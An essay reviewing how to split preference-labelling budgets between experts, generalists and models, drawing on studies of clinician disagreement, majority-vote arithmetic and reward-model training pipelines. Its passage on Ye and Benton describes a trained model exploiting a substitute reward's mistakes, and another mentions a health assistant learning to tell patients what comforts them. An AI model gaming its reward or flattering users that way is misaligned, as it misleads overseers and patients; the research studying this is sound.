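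Gordon and colleagues reported that giving proper weight to minority groups' labels lowered measured performance. They took this as a sign that "it is impossible to create a classifier that makes every user happy" (quoted in Coyne). Coyne treats jury learning as an example of giving annotators authority. But a developer who picks the jurors can determine the verdict, so the method does so only if someone else selects the jury or the developer follows a fair rule set in advance.

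### Choosing one standard openly

In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) argue that developers should decide whether to survey people's beliefs or apply one belief consistently. They asked three groups of 20 people to label the same 200 tweets as hateful or not. Agreement (kappa) was 0.20 in the group that gave personal opinions, 0.15 in the group given a short definition of hate speech, and 0.78 in the group given detailed guidelines.

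The jump to 0.78 shows that a developer who has settled on a standard can get most annotators to apply it. It doesn't show that the first group's disagreements were errors, because people can follow a rule they think is wrong. Outsiders can also read the guidelines and object to them, which they can't do with an average. But whoever writes the guidelines may overlook the views of people who weren't consulted.

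Clinicians can reach similar agreement about AI answers. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which six experienced clinicians judged 90 simulated conversations between chatbots and users, some of whom were at risk of suicide. After training, three clinicians rated each conversation on five aspects of safety, using a form with 30 specific items. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.77, far above any value in Jafari and colleagues' study.

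Spring Health's rubric classes a chatbot's failure to remind users that it is an AI as suboptimal but unlikely to cause direct harm. This rule settled in advance the question that divided Jafari and colleagues' psychiatrists, and a clinician who thought such reminders unnecessary could still apply it. All six clinicians who used the rubric worked for Spring Health and may have shared its approach to care. Even so, they were unanimous on only 75% of the ratings. When two clinicians disagreed, the most common split was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm".

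### Jafari and colleagues' recommendations

Jafari and colleagues anticipate the objection that more training or adjudication would have produced agreement. They reply that their psychiatrists had already trained together, and that longer discussion might produce conformity instead of independent judgment. Adjudication would also require someone to give up a defensible philosophy of care, and it assumes that a correct answer exists.

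The evidence only partly supports them. Bentley and colleagues' result suggests that a more specific rubric would have removed much of the measured disagreement. In *Beyond the Flag* (2026), three psychiatrists using a four-level rubric for suicide risk agreed closely, with weighted kappas of at least 0.94, although they compared only 20 posts and weren't judging AI answers. Poor guidelines are also common. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on training language models, cites an analysis that found at least one flaw, such as an unclear scale, in 77% of guidelines for human evaluation.

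Some of the apparent disagreement over philosophy is also about facts. A trial could measure, for example, how many users leave after a safe but cold reply. Jafari and colleagues acknowledge that further calibration might have narrowed the differences. Even with better instructions, though, a developer would still have to decide which philosophy to write into the rubric.

They recommend that every study report its raters' reliability and that developers disclose whose views shaped a system. They also make four more specific proposals:

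- Measure reliability separately for each quality, and average ratings only where it is adequate.
- Ask experts to state their clinical philosophy before they start, and keep it attached to their labels.
- Treat strong disagreement as a signal for human review or more cautious behaviour.
- Where the setting is known, as on a crisis line, give more weight to experts whose philosophy suits it.

Reporting reliability takes little effort and is clearly worthwhile. The first specific proposal would have ruled out averaging for all eight factors in the paper that made it. Lin and colleagues found that experts' descriptions of their standards mostly did not help predict their scores, so stated philosophies may be a poor guide to behaviour. Lin and colleagues still favour representing a range of expert views over imitating a single expert.

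Human review makes sense for disputed training data, where there is time to think. A reward model that predicts disagreement can help find the cases. When *Diverging Preferences* used one to pick the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, 21 involved a dispute about whether to refuse the request and 8 were ambiguous. But reviewers also need a standard, or they will only add one more opinion. If developers take the cautious course and have a chatbot refer the user elsewhere in every disputed case, they have adopted the view that expert one rejects. Jafari and colleagues themselves warn that breaking off a supportive conversation may do most harm to people who can't easily get professional care.

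### Should patients have a say?

Jafari and colleagues point out that patients, carers and peer supporters may have their own standards for a good reply, and that consulting only clinicians lets one profession decide what a good reply is. They expect a wider panel to disagree more.

Patients can fill two of Coyne's roles. They can provide evidence, because they know how a reply feels to someone in distress and may foresee harms that clinicians miss. For this, a wide range of experience matters more than exact representation. Patients could also have authority over trade-offs, such as how much risk of a missed emergency to accept to keep people talking to the chatbot. That would require a representative group, which is expensive. Röttger and colleagues estimate that capturing the range of views on a single item takes dozens or even hundreds of people, and they cite a project that recruited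 641 people to judge 15 texts. Such a panel could settle a few general questions but couldn't label thousands of preference pairs.

There are also reasons to limit users' influence. A patient who likes the confident answer about ibuprofen may not know that it leaves out a warning. Ghafouri and colleagues warn that a health assistant could learn to say what comforts patients at the time instead of what helps them later. Coyne notes that if the developer keeps the decision, people at least know who is responsible when something goes wrong.

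While developing its rubric, Spring Health invited comments from people who had experienced mental illness or suicidal thoughts, as well as from clinicians, researchers and AI developers. Licensed clinicians then applied the rubric. This gave patients some influence over the standard without asking them to make clinical judgments, but the company still decided which comments to accept. To give patients authority, the company would have to let a representative panel vote on contested items, such as whether a chatbot must remind users that it is an AI, and commit in advance to following the result.

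## How should a labelling budget be split between experts, generalists and models?

Suppose that an expert picks the better answer by the developer's chosen standard 85% of the time and a generalist 70%, and that generalists make their mistakes independently. A majority of three generalists is then right 78% of the time, a majority of five 84% and a majority of seven 87%. Since five generalists nearly match the expert, at these accuracies an expert is better value only if their label costs less than about five or six times as much as a generalist's.

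Few projects publish what they pay per label. Yang and colleagues paid medical experts $3,000 in 2019 to mark up 2,000 abstracts, or $1.50 per abstract. If the accuracies above had applied to that task, five generalists would have been cheaper only if each was paid less than 30 cents per abstract. More recent figures are hourly wages. OpenAI reportedly paid former bankers $150 an hour, though for other work. At that wage, five generalists who work at the same speed as the expert are cheaper if each earns less than $30 an hour.

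The answer changes if generalists share a misconception. Suppose it affects a fifth of the pairs, and each generalist is right on only 10% of those and 85% of the rest. Their average accuracy is still 70%, but a majority vote now improves it much less.

| Generalists per pair | Majority right, independent mistakes | Majority right, shared misconception |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 78% | 76% |
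| 5 | 84% | 78% |
| 7 | 87% | 79% |
| Very many | Nearly 100% | 80% |

In the right-hand column, one expert beats any number of generalists. A developer couldn't tell which column applied from the generalists' average accuracy alone.

### New pairs or second opinions?

Majority voting is also a wasteful way to buy training labels, because a reward model already pools labels across pairs. Random mistakes multiply the number of labels needed by 1/(1 − 2ε)², where ε is the error rate. The value of a label is therefore roughly proportional to

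$$(2p - 1)^2$$

where p is the annotator's accuracy. This gives 0.16 for a generalist and 0.49 for an expert. Three generalists who vote on one pair produce a single label that is right 78% of the time, worth 0.32. If they label three different pairs instead, their labels are worth 0.48 in total, almost the same as the expert's. So for training on new pairs, an expert is worth only about three times a generalist's price, or $150 an hour against $50.

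This assumes that new pairs cost nothing and that mistakes are random. Realistic medical or legal cases can be scarce, and then relabelling old pairs may be the only way to get more labels. Test pairs also need several labels, since a wrong label there counts against the better reward model. Without some repeated labels, a developer can't measure agreement.

### Sending hard pairs to experts

If the developer knew which fifth of the pairs the misconception affected, an expert could label those and three generalists could vote on each of the others. The labels would then be right 92% of the time, compared with 85% if one expert labelled every pair. If a label from an expert cost five times as much as one from a generalist, this would also cost about a third less.

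Disagreement is a misleading guide to those pairs here, because three generalists would split on 38% of the ordinary pairs and only 27% of the pairs where they share the misconception. Real data shows a milder version of the problem. In the medical abstracts, Yang and colleagues found a correlation of only about 0.3 between crowdworkers' agreement on a sentence and its difficulty, which they measured by comparing the crowdworkers' markings with a trained model's.

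Predicting difficulty from the text worked better. Expert labels for the 600 hardest abstracts helped the final model about as much as expert labels for 1,000 random ones. Giving the hardest sentences less weight in training, with no expert labels, helped slightly more than expert labels for the 1,000 random abstracts did. A developer should try this reweighting first, because it costs almost nothing.

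For preference pairs, a developer could first have experts and generalists label the same small random sample, then send experts the topics on which the two groups disagree. *RuleSafe-VL* (2026), a test of content moderation, instead reserves expert review for cases where the provisional judgments are unstable, conflict or depend on context, and for audits of subtle policy distinctions. The audits matter because judgments that share a mistake can be stable and agree with each other, so they might not otherwise be sent to experts.

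### People and models together

Models can do most of the labelling if people check enough of it. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, collected 40 million preference pairs from public sources and selected 26 million for training. The first stage of their process had eight rounds, each with four main steps:

1. People label some pairs, and language models label a larger set.
2. The researchers train a reward model on the models' labels and test it on the people's.
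3. Software searches the remaining pairs for ones that resemble the reward model's mistakes or uncertain choices, up to eight for each.
4. Language models label these new pairs, with similar human-labelled pairs in their instructions as examples. Several models vote on each label.

The first stage produced about a million pairs. The second stage used no new human labels. The best reward model so far checked the existing labels on tens of millions of pairs, and language models judged the pairs where it disagreed with the label. Another reward model, trained only on labels that people had verified, provided a further check.

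The resulting 8-billion-parameter reward model averaged 85.8% across seven tests. The best earlier open model, almost nine times as large, averaged 73.8%. The smaller model scored 92.8% on RM-Bench and 80.0% on JudgeBench. The much larger model trained on the general, science and code parts of HelpSteer3, with its specialist labels, scored 79.9% and 73.7% on the same two tests. The amount of data alone doesn't explain the result, since adding 12 million unchecked pairs didn't improve the starting model.

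Liu and colleagues also tested how much help the annotators needed. They had the same people label three similar sets of pairs with different kinds of support, then trained a reward model on each set.

| What the annotators had | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| No new labels (starting point) | 71.0 | |
| The conversation and the two answers | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| Also model-written notes on what the user wanted and how to judge it | 72.1 | 1.1 |
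| Also search engines, AI assistants and strict rules for checking | 74.2 | 3.2 |

In a separate comparison, labelling by models without human examples added only 0.1. So people who used models achieved much more than people alone or models alone. The 0.4 could easily be chance, because the three sets differed by up to 0.6 points before anyone relabelled them. The biggest improvement came when the annotators could also search the web and have code run, so AI advice may account for only part of it. The experiment didn't vary the annotators' qualifications, and a pharmacist might gain less from a search engine than a generalist would.

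HelpSteer3's annotators could not use language models at all. That rule may have reduced accuracy somewhat, but it is reasonable because an annotator who simply accepts an assistant's opinion adds no information and passes the assistant's biases into labels that appear to be human. Liu and colleagues required annotators to make the final judgment themselves. A developer could check that they do so by planting a wrong note on a few pairs and counting how many annotators follow it.

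### Saving expert feedback for later

A developer who spends the whole expert budget before training the language model has none left when it starts to write answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) tested ways of spreading the expert's work over the course of training. They trained one small model to write short stories and another to plan experiments in AI alignment research. In both cases, a model of similar strength supplied a substitute reward, and a stronger language model, standing in for a human expert, gave occasional scores and written comments.

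In one version of the method, the model trained against the substitute for 50 steps at a time, after which the expert scored about 100 new answers. A clear fall in the expert's scores meant that the model was exploiting the substitute's mistakes, so the researchers stopped training, collected fresh feedback on the latest answers and rewrote the substitute's grading instructions. They checked often because they found this over-optimisation hard to reverse.

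In another version, they fine-tuned the substitute on the expert's written assessments every few hundred steps, without waiting for the scores to fall. They compared both versions with training directly on the expert's scores, which took roughly 100,000 scores. The table gives each version's improvement as a share of the improvement from direct training.

| Substitute reward | Stories | Research plans |
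|---|---|---|
| Never updated | 8% | 39% |
| New grading instructions | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert samples | Up to 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned on written feedback | About 80% with up to 20 times fewer, or 100% with 3 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

Giving the substitute new instructions saved the largest number of expert samples, but on research plans it did no better than leaving the substitute unchanged. Fine-tuning the substitute worked much better, apparently because of the expert's comments. When the researchers fine-tuned the substitute for stories on the expert's scores alone, the model being trained began exploiting it within 200 steps of every update. Fine-tuning on comments alone worked as well as using both comments and scores. An expert's reasons are therefore worth collecting, even if the developer also wants a rating.

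Ye and Benton also tried asking for feedback on the answers that the substitute was least sure about, or on those where it differed most from the expert. Neither method worked better than choosing answers at random. They tested this only for grading instructions, which can hold just a handful of examples, so their result doesn't contradict the medical one, where experts replaced hundreds of faulty labels.

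The savings are probably smaller in practice than these figures suggest. The comparison is with the cost of paying people for 100,000 detailed assessments, which no developer would do, and writing a page of comments takes a person far longer than choosing between two answers. The same expert also judged the final results, so the experiment measures how well they pleased that expert. It still supports keeping part of the expert budget until training is under way.

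### Preparing experts to label

Unclear instructions can easily waste experts' time. *Thomson* includes a workflow for avoiding this. It starts by matching annotators to narrow specialties, because an experienced cardiologist may not be competent to label radiology. A language model then drafts the guidelines, a person revises them against a list of eight common flaws, such as ambiguous definitions, and a model checks for remaining flaws.

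The experts then separately label a small batch that the team has chosen for its variety and awkward cases. They discuss their differences, and the team updates the guidelines before releasing the rest of the data. After the full round, the team measures agreement and sends back only the disputed items. If two experts still can't agree, a neutral expert appointed in advance decides.

*Thomson* bases this advice on experience and does not compare the process with a simpler one. The most useful feature of the process is that experts always label before they talk. Agreement measured after a discussion will look high even if the guidelines are poor, so the figure to report is the one measured before the discussion. *RuleSafe-VL* also leaves its practice examples out of its agreement figures.

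*ShiJianBench* (2026), a test of AI investment advisers, also checked its guidelines with two people who had not helped to write them. They labelled 30 cases and agreed at least as well as the original annotators (0.9 and 0.78 on two qualities, against 0.75 and 0.71). Thirty cases are too few to show that the newcomers agreed more, but the guidelines evidently made sense to people who had missed the earlier discussions.

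A model can then apply the experts' standard to the rest of the data. *NewsBench* (2026), a test of AI news reporting, repeatedly revises an AI judge's instructions until the judge's agreement with expert labels stops improving or reaches a set level. The revised judge may fit those examples better than new ones, so a developer should set aside some expert labels for a final test.

### When the model knows more than the expert

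*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 50 unpublished research problems from theoretical physicists. A world expert could solve a typical one in about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 right, for $116 in total. The researchers initially marked several more of its answers wrong, but when they checked with the physicists who had supplied the problems, they found subtle errors in the physicists' own solutions. In each case, the corrected solution matched Astra's.

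Training a reward model on the original solutions would have led it to penalise correct physics. Suppose that a model is right on 98% of questions and an expert on 90%, with independent errors. When only one of them is right, it is the model 84% of the time, so a developer who always sided with the expert would lower accuracy from 98% to 90%. Meehl made the same point about clinicians overriding a formula.

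Experts can still decide between conflicting answers. The physicists recognised their mistakes when they rechecked their work after seeing a different answer. If the expert in the example studied both solutions whenever they conflicted and chose correctly 95% of the time, overall accuracy would rise to about 99%. A second model could provide the answers for comparison, so that the expert would read only the cases where the two conflict.

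Audits of random samples can catch some of the mistakes that both answers share. If an expert checks 300 random labels and finds no errors, the true error rate is probably below 1%, provided the expert would notice an error. Checking is also quicker than writing from scratch. In *Thomson*, a model turned reference answers to legal questions into lists of criteria. Experts found that 12% of the criteria needed revision and that more than half of the questions needed no changes.

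Experts can approve a model-written rubric and still disagree with the model's scores. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* reports a small check in which expert graders rated every model-written rubric acceptable or mainly acceptable, yet the model's scores had a correlation of only 0.54 with theirs. An auditor should therefore score some answers before seeing the model's scores.

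Experts' role in writing rubrics is less secure, because models given good reference answers already write useful ones. Experts may keep an advantage in deciding what is worth asking for. Chandra and colleagues report from experience, without having measured it, that AI agents asked for new research problems dwell on details physicists consider uninteresting and are poor at switching to a more promising question. These weaknesses could change quickly as agents develop.

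Experts' most durable role is supplying outcomes. A pathologist who examines a biopsy, or a chemist who runs a reaction, provides a fact that no model can infer from the text of two answers. This evidence is slow and expensive to collect, but it is valuable even if the expert is no better a judge than the model. Where it is available, I would rank it above another round of expert preferences.

### A pilot

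A developer can find out whether experts are worth their price on a particular task as follows.

1. Collect about 550 typical pairs whose better answer is known from a test, an outcome or a slow review by people outside the pilot. If the groups' errors are independent, this gives roughly an 80% chance of detecting a gap between 85% and 78% accuracy.
2. Screen the guidelines, and let experts and generalists practise on other pairs.
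3. Have one expert, five generalists and a strong model label every pair separately. Give the people the same tools, and record the time and cost.
4. Compare single labels with majorities of three and five. Look for topics on which most of the generalists make the same mistake, because hiring more of them won't help there.
5. On the remaining topics, divide (2p − 1)² by the price of a label for each group. An expert who is right 85% of the time at $10 scores 0.049, and a generalist who is right 70% of the time at $2 scores 0.08, so the generalist is the better buy.
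6. Spend equal sums on expert and generalist labels for new pairs, train a reward model on each set, and compare the two on unused pairs with known answers. Detecting a difference of a point or two will take thousands of test pairs.
7. Pay for experts only on the topics where their labels produce the better reward model, and repeat the comparison when the language model changes.
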